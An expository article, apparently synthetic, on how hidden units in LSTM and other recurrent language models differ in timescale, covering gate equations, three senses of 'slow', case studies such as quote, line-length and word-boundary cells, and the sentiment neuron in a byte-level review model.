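# Slow and fast hidden units in recurrent language models

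## Hidden units, gates, and what slow and fast mean

A recurrent language model is a neural network that reads a text one piece at a time and estimates, after each piece, what comes next. It carries a fixed number of values, called hidden units, from one piece to the next, and these hold everything it retains of the earlier text. The units of a trained model differ widely in how fast they change. In a model that reads single letters, one unit may keep nearly the same value from an opening quotation mark to the closing one, while another changes at almost every letter. Researchers call such units slow and fast, and compare them to learn how the model stores and discards information.

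Most of this work concerns the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1990s design that was the usual recurrent network for language before transformers became dominant. A transformer stores an entry for every earlier piece of text, so its memory grows with the length of the text. Several newer designs have returned to a fixed-size memory, and *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) lists RWKV, Mamba, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet as examples. Some of these are state space models, in which stored numbers also decay at different rates.

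### Predicting the next token

A token is the piece of text that a model reads in one step. It may be a byte, a character, part of a word or a whole word. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) uses characters. The paper's copy of *War and Peace* contains 87 different characters, so the network outputs 87 probabilities at each step. It multiplies its top layer of units by a matrix of weights to get one score per character. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

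Training adjusts the weights over millions of characters to raise the probability the network gives to the character that actually came next. It doesn't assign any unit a role or a speed. An open quotation mark affects the text until the quotation closes, while the letter "q" mostly affects the next letter. To predict both kinds of effect well, a network needs to keep some information for a long time and replace other information immediately.

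The simplest recurrent network computes its new state from the current token and the old state:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is a list of numbers representing the current token, $h_{t-1}$ holds the units' values after the previous token, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights, $b$ holds a learned constant for each unit, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network recomputes every unit at every token. A unit's old value is only one of many inputs to its new value, so the unit keeps its value only if the weights reproduce it each time.

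### The gates of an LSTM unit

An LSTM gives each unit a stored value, the cell state $c_t$, and a separate output, the hidden state $h_t$, which is what the rest of the network receives. Two equations govern them:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1, and the candidate $g_t$ is a number between −1 and 1. The network computes all four afresh at each token, for each unit, from the current token and the previous hidden state:

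$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

The input and output gates have the same form, each with its own weights. The candidate uses tanh instead of the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a unit's cell holds 2.0, and at the next token the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −1. The cell keeps 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8, adds 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, and now holds 1.3. If the output gate is 0.1, the other units receive only 0.1 × tanh(1.3), or about 0.09, while the cell still holds 1.3.

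When the forget gate is at 1 and the input gate is at 0, a unit keeps its value unchanged. When the forget gate is at 0 and the input gate is at 1, it replaces the old value with the new candidate. When both are at 1, it adds each candidate to a running total, which is how a unit can count. When both are at 0, its value becomes 0. In trained units, the gates are mostly somewhere between these extremes, and their settings change as the network reads the text.

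The original LSTM could not forget in this way. It had only input and output gates, and later researchers added the forget gate so that a cell could reset itself (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015, *LSTM*). Greff and colleagues compared the standard design with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate and the tanh on the output were the most critical components. They did not test language modelling, but the result is consistent with the equations, in which a cell without a forget gate can lose an old value only by adding something that cancels it.

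The output gate can make a unit's output change quickly while its cell state stays steady, so the unit's measured speed depends on which of the two is recorded. For example, a cell state can stay at 1.3 for a hundred tokens while the output gate moves between 0.1 and 0.9, which moves the output between about 0.09 and 0.78. Karpathy and colleagues plotted the tanh of the cell state, and *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) used the same quantity.

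*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, as a simpler alternative to the LSTM. The GRU has no separate cell. An update gate $z$ mixes the old value with a new candidate, $h_t = z\,h_{t-1} + (1-z)\,\tilde h_t$, and a reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Karpathy and colleagues swap $z$ and $1-z$, so an update gate near 1 overwrites the old value in their version but keeps it in the original.

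### Three meanings of "slow"

Each unit has its own gates, so it can have its own speed. When Cho and colleagues proposed the GRU, they expected units that capture short-range dependencies to reset often and units that capture long-range ones to keep their update gates mostly active. The literature uses "slow" in at least three senses.

*Activation persistence* is how long a unit's value stays nearly the same. You can see it in a trace, the series of values the unit takes as the model reads a text.

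A hidden unit's *processing timescale* describes how long old input affects its value. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020) measures it by giving a model the same passage after two different beginnings. The unit's values differ at the start of the shared passage, and the processing timescale is the number of tokens it takes for that difference to fall by half.

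A unit's *representational timescale* is the number of tokens in which its stored value would shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7, if nothing new arrived. The term comes from *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (Mahto, Turek and colleagues, 2020), which computes the timescale from the forget gate alone by assuming that no information returns to the unit through other units. *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2018) gives the rule of thumb that a forget gate near 1 − 1/T holds information for about T steps.

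A hidden unit's value can change quickly even when the unit forgets slowly. Suppose a unit's forget gate stays at 0.95 while tokens alternately write +1 and −1 into its cell. Its value settles into a swing between about +0.51 and −0.51, changing sign at every token, so on a plot it looks as fast as a unit can be. Yet each write fades by only 5% per token, so about 36% of it (0.95²⁰) remains after 20 tokens. If the token 20 steps back had written nothing instead of +1, the present value would be about 0.36 lower. However, the cell adds that old write to all the later ones, and the rest of the network receives only the total.

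Now suppose a unit in a character model has its forget gate at 0 and its input gate at 1, and its candidate is close to +1 for a lowercase letter and close to −1 for anything else. The unit's value stays near +1 through all nine letters of "timescale". It carries nothing from one letter to the next, although its steady trace looks like memory. The value stays the same because the unit computes it afresh at each letter, and every letter is lowercase. If all the earlier text were replaced but the current letter stayed the same, the unit's value after that letter would be the same too.

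A unit's activity can therefore persist for a long time without any memory, and it can change constantly even when the unit remembers a good deal. Processing and representational timescale agree in both of these units, but they can also differ. Suppose a unit has a forget gate of 0 and fully open input and output gates, and its candidate's only input is the unit's own previous output, with a weight of 3. The unit then settles at about +0.98 or −0.98, depending on where it started, and stays there until a strong input pushes it to the other value. Its forget gate retains nothing, but the unit still holds one bit of information indefinitely because its output returns that bit as new input.

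| Invented unit | Activation persistence | Processing timescale | Representational timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate 0.95, alternating writes | changes at every token | 14 tokens | about 19.5 tokens |
| Forget gate 0, rewrites "lowercase letter" | the length of the word | 1 token | 0 |
| Forget gate 0, fed its own output | until a strong input comes | until a strong input comes | 0 |

Loops of this kind matter in practice and usually run through many units. In *Intrinsic timescale placement shapes temporal computation and learning in recurrent networks*, Abulikemu, Suckling and Mamalakis (2026) trained small networks in which all units shared one leak rate. They then fed in random noise and estimated each unit's speed from how quickly its activity stopped resembling its recent past. They measured the variety of speeds by the standard deviation of their logarithms, which is 0 when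 all units are alike. This was 0.046 without connections between units, 0.296 with fixed random connections, and 1.076 with trained connections. The connections therefore gave units with identical leaks widely different speeds, although these networks were not language models and their units had no gates that respond to input.

Neuroscientists ran into the same ambiguity with brain recordings. Zeraati, Levina and colleagues warn in their review, *Neural timescales from a computational perspective* (2024), that the decay time fitted to a neuron's activity does not in general equal the time constant in that neuron's equation. They also distinguish the timescale of spontaneous activity from that of responses to a stimulus. Both lengthen from sensory areas to higher ones, but within single neurons the two are uncorrelated. So a ranking of units by one measure is weak evidence about their ranking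 by another, and a claim that a unit is slow means little unless the measure is specified.

### Tokens of different sizes

All three measures count tokens, and the amount of text in a token varies between models. Radford and colleagues' network updates its 4,096 units at every byte, while the main network in Chien and colleagues' study updates once per word. Chien and colleagues also study a character model, and in both models they treat units with a processing timescale below three tokens as insensitive to context. Their test novel, *Anna Karenina* in English, has 427,804 words and 1,965,719 characters, or about 4.6 characters per word. Three words are therefore roughly 14 characters, while three characters are less than one average word. A unit in the word model could fall below the three-token threshold even though a unit covering the same amount of text in the character model would easily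 exceed it.

The number of words over which a forget gate retains information also depends on whether the tokens are words or characters. At 0.95, a forget gate keeps 36% of a value over 20 tokens, which is 20 words in a word-level model and a little over four in a character-level model. For a character-level unit to keep 36% over 20 words, its gate would have to stay near 0.989.

Current models mostly read word parts, whose size depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text. Llama 3's tokens average 4.4 bytes, compared with 3.7 for Llama 2, according to *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024). Token size also depends on the kind of text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 1B's tokens average 3.92 characters in one collection of poetry and 4.70 in analyses of narratives. Token size varies much more for single words. *How Long Is a Piece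 of String?* (2026) finds that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between four and nine tokens, and concludes that token counts "are not a stable unit of length".

A timescale of 20 characters and one of 20 words are results about different problems, even after multiplying by 4.6 to convert words to characters. A character model has to spell, so some of its units must keep track of what has happened since the last space, which a word model doesn't need to do. Tallec and Ollivier make a related point about the unit of time. Inserting a small, fixed number of blanks between the elements of a sequence can make a task impossible for an ordinary recurrent network to learn, even though the content is the same. Gates help because they let a network slow its updates to match.

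### Why a fixed-size state has to lose something

Radford and colleagues describe the hidden state as an online summary of the sequence so far. A summary of fixed size cannot keep everything in a long enough text. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this by counting, for a model that must read a random string and then repeat it. If two strings leave the model in the same state, it will produce the same output for both, and at least one of the copies will be wrong. The model can therefore copy at most one string per possible state. With D different tokens there are Dᴸ strings of length L, which soon exceeds the number of states as L grows. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) proves a similar limit on how many key-value pairs a model with a fixed-size state can recall. This limit depends on the size of the model and its vocabulary,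 however long the text.

In principle, these limits matter only for long sequences. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A model could keep everything up to that length, but beyond it, if the tokens are random, it must lose old information to store each new token. Trained networks lose information much sooner. Jelassi and colleagues trained an LSTM and a Mamba model to copy strings of up to 50 tokens. Both learned to do this perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. Lack of room is a poor explanation for a failure just past 50 tokens. In practice, what a model keeps depends on the updates it has learned, which is a reason to look at individual units and their gates.

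Keeping a summary up to date can also take more memory than storing it. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (2026) works this out for a count over a moving window, such as the number of commas in the last 100 tokens. The count fits in seven bits, but to keep it exact, the model must know whether each token leaving the window was a comma, which takes on the order of 100 bits. A leaky unit that multiplies its value by 0.95 at every token and adds 1 at each comma doesn't need this record, because it can update its count from the count alone. The count is less precise, since old commas fade gradually instead of leaving at a definite point. An LSTM cell with a steady forget gate keeps this kind of fading count, and the size of its leak roughly determines how far back the summary reaches.

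In the oldest studies, researchers plot traces, the values of single units over a text, and look for units that follow something recognisable, such as quotation marks or the sentiment of a review. Researchers next measured all the units, sometimes using recorded values and gates and sometimes using the response to a change in the earlier text. Ablation tests whether the model uses what a unit appears to hold, by setting the unit to zero and seeing what the model then does worse. Other researchers treat the whole network as approximately linear and look for slow directions that don't correspond to any single unit. Some instead fix the units' speeds before training and see whether prediction improves. The most recent work measures decay inside state space models.

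## Case studies of single units in text and code

Karpathy and colleagues trained character-level LSTMs on *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and on the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million), and looked for cells whose activity followed recognisable patterns. They printed passages with each character coloured by the value of one cell, from red where the tanh of the cell state was −1 to blue where it was +1. It was already possible to choose weights by hand that make an LSTM cell track quotation marks, but to their knowledge nobody had shown that training on real text produces such weights.

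The traces in this study and its successors mostly have one of three shapes. A switch changes at one event and keeps its new value until another event. A ramp, or counter, moves by a small step at each token or at each event of a particular kind. A pulse leaves its resting value for a token or so and then returns. Switches are slow and pulses are fast by activation persistence, while a ramp changes steadily but takes a long time to change much.

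### Switches

Karpathy and colleagues found a cell that turns on inside quotations. In Linux kernel code, they found cells that turn on inside comments and strings, and inside the parentheses after an "if". The value of another cell grows as the code is indented further.

In C, a quotation mark can open or close a string, so a cell that tracks strings has to respond to it in opposite ways, depending on whether a string is open. An LSTM cell can do this because its candidate value depends on its own previous output as well as on the current character. Suppose the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0 at every character except a quotation mark, so the cell keeps its value. At a quotation mark, the two gates swap values, and the candidate is the tanh of −3 times the previous output. With the output gate fully open, the cell then flips between about −0.98 outside strings and +0.98 inside them,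 however long each string is.

The same letter can appear inside or outside a quotation, so the quote cell's value can't depend on the current character alone. Some part of the state must have carried the information from the opening quotation mark. The coloured text doesn't show whether the quote cell stores this information itself or copies its value from another unit at each character.

In one printed example, the quote cell stays on for about 230 characters. Training propagated each error back through at most 100 characters, so an error at the end of this quotation had no direct effect on how the network treated the opening mark. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on patterns shorter than 100 characters and then generalise to longer ones.

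The gate equations make this plausible. A rule like "keep the value unless a quotation mark comes" does not depend on how many characters have passed, so a cell that has learned it from short quotations can apply it to long ones. But the cell must keep its value almost perfectly. If it relies on its forget gate alone, a gate at 0.99 leaves 37% of the value after 100 characters and 10% after 230, while a gate at 0.999 leaves 79% after 230. The paper does not test this explanation by following a quote cell through training. It does report that the network's predictions early in training most resemble those of a model that uses only one previous character, and later those of models that use two, three and four. This fits a progression from short patterns to long ones, but four characters is far shorter than a 100-character quotation.

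The 230-character quotation is also a single passage, and the same LSTMs do less well on average. Karpathy and colleagues tested the kernel model on closing braces, which can come hundreds of characters after the braces they match, and compared it with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it. The LSTM's advantage was slight when the opening brace was within 20 characters, grew until the distance reached about 60, and then slowly shrank. The *War and Peace* model also made little use of names that had just appeared. If it failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time, it almost always failed on the same letters the second time. Remembering a name requires storing a sequence of letters, which is more than the one of two values that a switch has to store.

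### Ramps and counters

The line-length cell's value starts high on each line and declines slowly with each character until the next newline. In *War and Peace*, newlines come about every 70 characters. The LSTM predicts them clearly better than the 20-gram model, whose context is usually too short to include the start of the line. Karpathy and colleagues note that the line-length cell seems well suited to this task.

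A cell whose value declines over a line of text could be counting characters or leaking. Suppose it holds 2.0 at the start of the line. If its forget gate is 1 and it adds −0.025 at each character, it holds 0.25 after 70 characters. If its forget gate is 0.97 and it adds nothing, it holds 0.24. The first decline is a straight line and the second is a curve, but this difference is hard to judge from shades of blue. Yet the representational timescale is infinite for the counting cell and about 33 characters for the leaking one.

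Artificial tasks give cleaner examples of counting. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) describes an LSTM with eight units that learned to recognise strings that interleave six kinds of bracket and close each kind correctly. Six of its cell states behaved like separate counters, moving in even steps as brackets opened and closed. Each counter steps at its own kind of bracket and holds its value in between, so it combines two of the shapes.

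A counter can also control when a network stores something else. *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (2018) analyses a 100-unit LSTM that reads 300 tokens and must then report the middle one. A linear fit to its cell state recovers the current position almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). At least one unit's activation rises linearly up to the middle token and then falls to nearly 0. We would expect this pattern if the network counts until it reaches the token it must store and then drops the count. Counting from the start always works in this task because every sequence has the same length, but it rarely works in real text.

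A model can also keep track of line length without a line-length unit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied the same task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transformer made by Anthropic. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the model's internal values. A linear formula predicted the number of characters since the last newline very well from these values (R² = 0.985). But when they averaged the values for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. Removing those dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline, so the model uses this count. The result doesn't carry over directly to an LSTM, because a transformer can recompute the count from the earlier text at every token. But it shows that a quantity can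 be easy to read off even when the model spreads it over several directions.

### Pulses at the ends of words

At the fast end, the best-studied units mark the ends of words. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, found one in a 256-unit LSTM trained on English Wikipedia with the spaces left in. They ran the training text through the model again and noted the five places where each unit's activation was strongest. The activation of this unit, which they call the word unit, rises and falls within a few letters and often peaks at the last letter of a word. The unit also responds at the end of a shorter word inside a longer one, like "it" in "its" or "according" in "accordingly".

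The peaks could mean that a familiar string of letters has ended, or that a space is about to come. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez favour the first explanation. The unit doesn't peak at a closing bracket, although a space is likely to follow one, and its activation correlates at only 0.08 with the probability that the model gives to a space. But this low correlation also weakens the case for their own label. The model should give a space a high probability at the end of most words, so a clean marker of word ends would show a much higher correlation. They give no figure for how well the peaks match the actual ends of words.

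Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, trained character models on Wikipedia text in English, German and Italian, with all spaces removed so that the models could not learn to predict them. They took 10,000 positions from each language, half of them at the last letter of a word, and computed the correlation between each unit's activation and a variable that was 1 at the end of a word and 0 elsewhere. Only a few units had high correlations. The best were between 0.57 and 0.69 in the LSTMs, and between 0.40 and 0.46 in simple recurrent networks without gates.

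The traces of the best LSTM units show what the units respond to and where they make errors. In "co-produced", the English unit separates "co-" from "produced" and has a weaker peak after "pro". In the surname "Buttrich", it peaks after "but" because the network has not yet read the rest of the name. The German unit divides "Hauptaufgabe" (main task) into "haupt", "auf" and "gabe". The Italian unit does not peak at the word boundary inside the fixed expression "Sommo Pontefice", a title of the Pope.

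Hahn and Baroni measured how well one unit marks word ends by choosing a single threshold on its activation using 1,000 positions and testing it on a million others. Half the positions were word ends, so guessing would be right half the time. No word or beginning of a word appeared in both sets, so remembering particular words could not help.

| Language | Correlation of the best LSTM unit with word ends | Accuracy with that unit alone | Accuracy with all units |
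|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.58 | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| German | 0.69 | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Italian | 0.57 | 75.5% | 82.9% |

One unit therefore carries much of the information about word ends, but in English and Italian other units add to it. The single German unit does slightly better than the whole layer, but this may only be because the whole-layer classifier had few training examples for its thousand or so inputs.

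The German unit's errors led Hahn and Baroni to conclude that it tracks salient boundaries at several levels, not just word boundaries, though the two often coincide. Of the 30 word boundaries that the unit most often missed, 24 lay in common sequences such as "bis zu" (up to), and three in names of cities such as Los Angeles. Its false boundaries often came after real parts of words, such as "haupt" in "Hauptstadt" (capital).

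These units are fast only in the sense that their activations don't persist for long. The last letter of "produced" alone does not show that a word has ended, so the unit's peak must depend on earlier letters. The unit may store that information in its own cell or receive it from other units. Neither study measured how long the unit keeps responding to an old letter.

### Searching for a pattern with LSTMVis

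Inspecting units one at a time is laborious in a network with hundreds of them. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) lets the user start from a phrase instead. The user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool finds every unit whose value stays at or above the threshold throughout the phrase. In the paper's example, the phrase is "a little prince", and raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 leaves fewer units. The user can also require the units to be below the threshold at the word before the phrase, the word after it, or both. This removes units that stay on for a longer stretch and leaves those that turn on and off with the phrase.

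The tool then searches the rest of the text for passages with the same pattern. For each passage, it counts how many units in the user's set are on throughout. It ranks the passages by this count, breaks ties partly in favour of those with fewer other units on throughout, and shows the top 50. Matches can be any length. The user can colour them by part of speech or another annotation to see what they have in common.

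Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language with brackets nested up to four deep. They selected the start of a stretch at the fourth level, and the search returned other stretches of various lengths at that level. They then used a word-level LSTM with two layers and 650 units, trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with grammatical annotations. A search from "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, though they began with different words. A search from "has invited" returned verb phrases.

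This suggests that the network distinguishes the two kinds of phrase, but the tool chooses the top 50 matches for their similarity to the selected passage. Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool can't confirm a hypothesis of this kind. They therefore identified which units were on for each noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the collection, and plotted these patterns in two dimensions. The two kinds of phrase fell into largely separate regions. The pattern across a set of units separates them, so no single unit needs to stand for "noun phrase".

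### What hand-picked examples cannot show

A few striking traces don't show how common such units are. Karpathy and colleagues report several interpretable cells but no count. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez recognised a meaningful pattern in about 40 of their 256 units, but they judged this by eye from five passages per unit. Those passages were the extremes out of millions of characters, so they reveal little about what the unit does the rest of the time. Strobelt and colleagues looked at many models and rarely found a single meaningful unit in text, apart from units for quotes, brackets and commas. They found such units more easily in a model of pop and rock chords, where the same progressions recur. The count also depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. In an early version of their analysis, Hahn and Baroni required a correlation of at least 0.70 and missed their boundary units, the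 best of which reaches 0.69.

A trace also doesn't show that the model uses the unit. The line-length cell declines towards each newline and the LSTM predicts newlines well, but the LSTM could be using other units that hold the same information. Ablating the cell could show whether the model uses it, as ablation did for the six dimensions that Gurnee and colleagues removed from their transformer, but Karpathy and colleagues did not try this.

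A label that fits a few passages may also fail on the next one. In *DeepBase*, Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) plotted four units of an LSTM that completes database queries one character at a time. One unit seemed to dip at spaces, and another seemed to be active within the words "FROM" and "table". They call these observations "simply guesses on a small string". To test a guess with their system, the researcher writes it as a function that gives a number for each character, such as 1 for every letter of the keyword "SELECT" and 0 elsewhere. The system then scores all the units against this function over a whole dataset, for example by correlation. This shows how often a label is right or wrong, and is essentially how Hahn and Baroni tested for boundary units.

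Even a good score applies only to text like the test set. Gurnee and colleagues found parts of their transformer that normally attend from one newline to the previous one, which helps the model measure the line. When they inserted "@@" into a line of ordinary prose, these parts also attended to the inserted characters, and the model no longer predicted the newline correctly. In code diffs, "@@" is a delimiter and a sensible place to start counting. Most other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, so a researcher who tested the label on ordinary prose would probably never have found the exception.

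## The sentiment unit in a model of product reviews

Radford and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next byte and found that one of its units closely tracks the sentiment of a review. A unit that tracks quotation marks or newlines has an exact cue, because each is a single character, whereas sentiment depends on words, on negation and sometimes on how a whole sentence turns out.

They trained it on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014. The reviews come to about 38 billion bytes, or roughly 460 bytes each. The network has one layer of 4,096 units and is a multiplicative LSTM, a variant that replaces the previous hidden state in the gate equations with a product:

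$$m_t = (W_{mx}\,x_t) \odot (W_{mh}\,h_{t-1})$$

The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry, so each byte in effect has its own weights for reading the old state. The cell update is the same as in a standard LSTM, and each unit still has its own forget gate. In preliminary runs, this variant learned faster than a standard LSTM.

Training took a month on four graphics processors. Errors were propagated back through at most 256 bytes, but the network kept its state from one stretch of text to the next. Newlines separated the reviews in the training text. When Radford and colleagues tested the network on reviews containing newlines, they replaced the newlines with spaces to stop the network from resetting its state. They evidently expected it to have learned that text before a newline is irrelevant to what follows.

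### How a classifier exposed one unit

To find out what the state contained, Radford and colleagues ran the network over reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. They took the tanh of all 4,096 cell states after the last byte and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a review is positive:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of unit $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. The fit minimises the classification error plus an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$. The penalty rises at the same rate however small the weight is, so a unit gets a nonzero weight only if this reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Most weights end up at exactly zero. When Radford and colleagues looked at the nonzero weights, a single unit stood out.

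On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. A histogram of the unit's final values has two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit holds almost all the information the model retains about sentiment.

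This also explains why their classifier needed so few labels. According to *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), an OpenAI post by the same researchers and two colleagues, 11 labelled sentences were enough for it to match an earlier network trained on 6,920. Rakesh Chada used no labels in *Sentiment Neuron* (2017), a re-analysis of the released model on Yelp business reviews. Calling a review positive whenever the unit's final value was above zero gave about 93.67% accuracy, compared with 94.86% for a classifier fitted to all the units with the full set of labels.

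### Whether other units hold the same information

The L1 penalty can make sentiment look concentrated in fewer units than it is. If two units carry the same information, the fit tends to give the weight to the one with the clearer signal and leave the other near zero. So although a single large weight is good evidence that its unit is informative, the other units may be informative too.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by fitting new classifiers with and without the unit. They used the released weights and four collections of reviews, three of which consisted of short texts.

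| Test set | All units | Sentiment unit alone | All units except the sentiment unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film reviews) | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |

The sentiment unit alone is nearly sufficient on IMDB, but using it alone lowers the score by about three points on each of the short collections. Removing it lowers the score by less than one point on every collection. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 100 units at random, 1,000 times over, and most of these sets did better on the Stanford sentences than the sentiment unit did. Comparing 100 units with one favours the random sets, but the result does show that information about sentiment is spread widely through the state. The original conclusion was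 too strong because, although one unit summarises sentiment well, the other units contain most of the same information.

These deletions affected only the classifier's input. The sentiment unit was still active while the network read each review, and the other units may have got some of their information from it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the network could track sentiment without the unit. Setting the unit to zero during reading, and then testing the others, would test this.

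A unit of this kind reappears when researchers train the network again. In a later version of their paper, Radford and colleagues report a second model, trained with a small change in how its weights were parameterised, whose best single unit reached 92.42% on IMDB. NVIDIA's code repository *sentiment discovery* (2017) documents another reproduction, in which the best unit was number 1285; in OpenAI's model it is number 2388. Unit 1285 scored 86.71% on the Stanford sentences, compared with 91.27% for a classifier that used 107 units. In some training runs the unit is high for negative reviews instead of positive ones, as Donnelly and Roegiest found in their reproduction. The sign makes no difference to the network, because the weights applied to the unit's output can change sign too.

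In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) cut the training time from a month to about four hours by using 128 processors. Their fastest run reached 90.1% on the Stanford sentences and 90.4% on IMDB, a little below the original. These figures come from classifiers on the whole state, so they are evidence that the representation can be reproduced, but not that the single unit can.

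The amount of training text seems to matter a lot. Denk (2018), in the bachelor's thesis *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, trained ordinary LSTMs on subsets of the Amazon reviews. No sentiment unit appeared with 200,000 reviews, but one did with 20 million. The same procedure found no unit for happy and sad song lyrics, but the reason may be the small training set of 57,650 lyrics rather than the concept. Ferreira and Whitehead (2019), in *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment*, trained a multiplicative LSTM of the same size on piano arrangements of video game music and controlled the sentiment of its output through several units instead of one.

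### Setting the unit by hand

A language model can also generate text by repeatedly choosing a next byte from its predicted probabilities and taking that byte as input. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 throughout this process. The model produced reviews such as one that begins "Best hammock ever!" when the unit was at +1, and complaints about blank packages and broken products when it was at −1. The rest of the network must therefore use the unit's value, which a trace or a classifier cannot establish.

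The control is imperfect. One of the negative samples opens with "Great little item" before it turns to a complaint. Radford and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contains more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Chada held the unit positive and tried to counteract it by starting a review with "I can't", but the model continued with "wait to try the other flavors".

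These are a few printed samples, with no count of how often the sentiment came out as intended. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) made such a count for another multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*. They gave the model 1,000 real reviews from each of two sites, generated 20 new reviews from each, and used a separate classifier to check whether the sentiment had stayed the same. For Amazon reviews, it stayed the same in 70.7% of cases with the unit fixed and 63.2% without. For Yelp reviews, the figures were 70.1% and 71.0%, too close to count as a difference given standard errors of more than a point.

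This effect is modest, but the model had just processed a whole review with the desired sentiment, so the unit was probably already near the right value. Fixing the unit might change much more if the model generated a review from an empty state.

### Why sentiment might settle on one unit

Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the model represents sentiment so neatly. One of their two conjectures is that sentiment strongly predicts the rest of a review. If a reviewer begins by calling a kettle useless, the words "waste" and "returned" become more likely for hundreds of bytes, and a network that tracks the reviewer's opinion will predict them better. Denk's results fit this conjecture, since a small training set gives the network fewer chances to learn such a long-range pattern.

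A network may store sentiment because it is useful, but that doesn't explain why so much of it would be in one unit. Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, found that transformers represent sentiment mostly along one direction, which need not match any single unit. When they removed this direction at every token, accuracy at classifying the sentiment of a set of Stanford sentences fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Transformers don't have an LSTM's gates, so a compact representation of sentiment can arise without them.

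The other conjecture is that the gates may explain why sentiment aligns with a single unit. An LSTM multiplies each cell by its own forget gate at every byte. Suppose a network stored sentiment as the sum of two cells, each holding 1.0, and their forget gates stayed at 0.99 and 0.90. After 20 bytes, the cells would hold about 0.82 and 0.12. Their sum would fall from 2.0 to 0.94, and their difference would grow from 0 to 0.70, which could disturb anything else the network stored in that difference. To prevent this, the network would have to keep the two gates equal at every byte, whereas storing sentiment in one cell would involve only one gate.

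I find no problem with this argument as far as it goes, but it describes a preference at most.

Radford and colleagues did not test the role of elementwise gates, for example by training a comparable network without them. A student project at the University of Freiburg, *concept neurons*, found that some parts of speech could be read from one unit of a byte-level LSTM, while others needed several. Later research on sentiment in recurrent networks, including *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), has focused on review classifiers, where the slow directions known as line attractors span many units.

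### How slow the unit is

Radford and colleagues published the unit's trace over six IMDB reviews, picked at random from 100 with high contrast. They coloured each byte on a scale from red for negative to green for positive. They describe the unit as an online estimate of the review's local sentiment, which implies that it follows the current passage as well as the overall verdict.

The sentiment unit shifts most visibly at strong words, and OpenAI points to large shifts at "best" and "horrendous". The unit also changes at the ends of phrases and sentences. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it moves in the negative direction after "lost" and again at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. As with the quote cell, the trace doesn't show whether the unit itself or other units carried the effect of "lost" to the end of the sentence.

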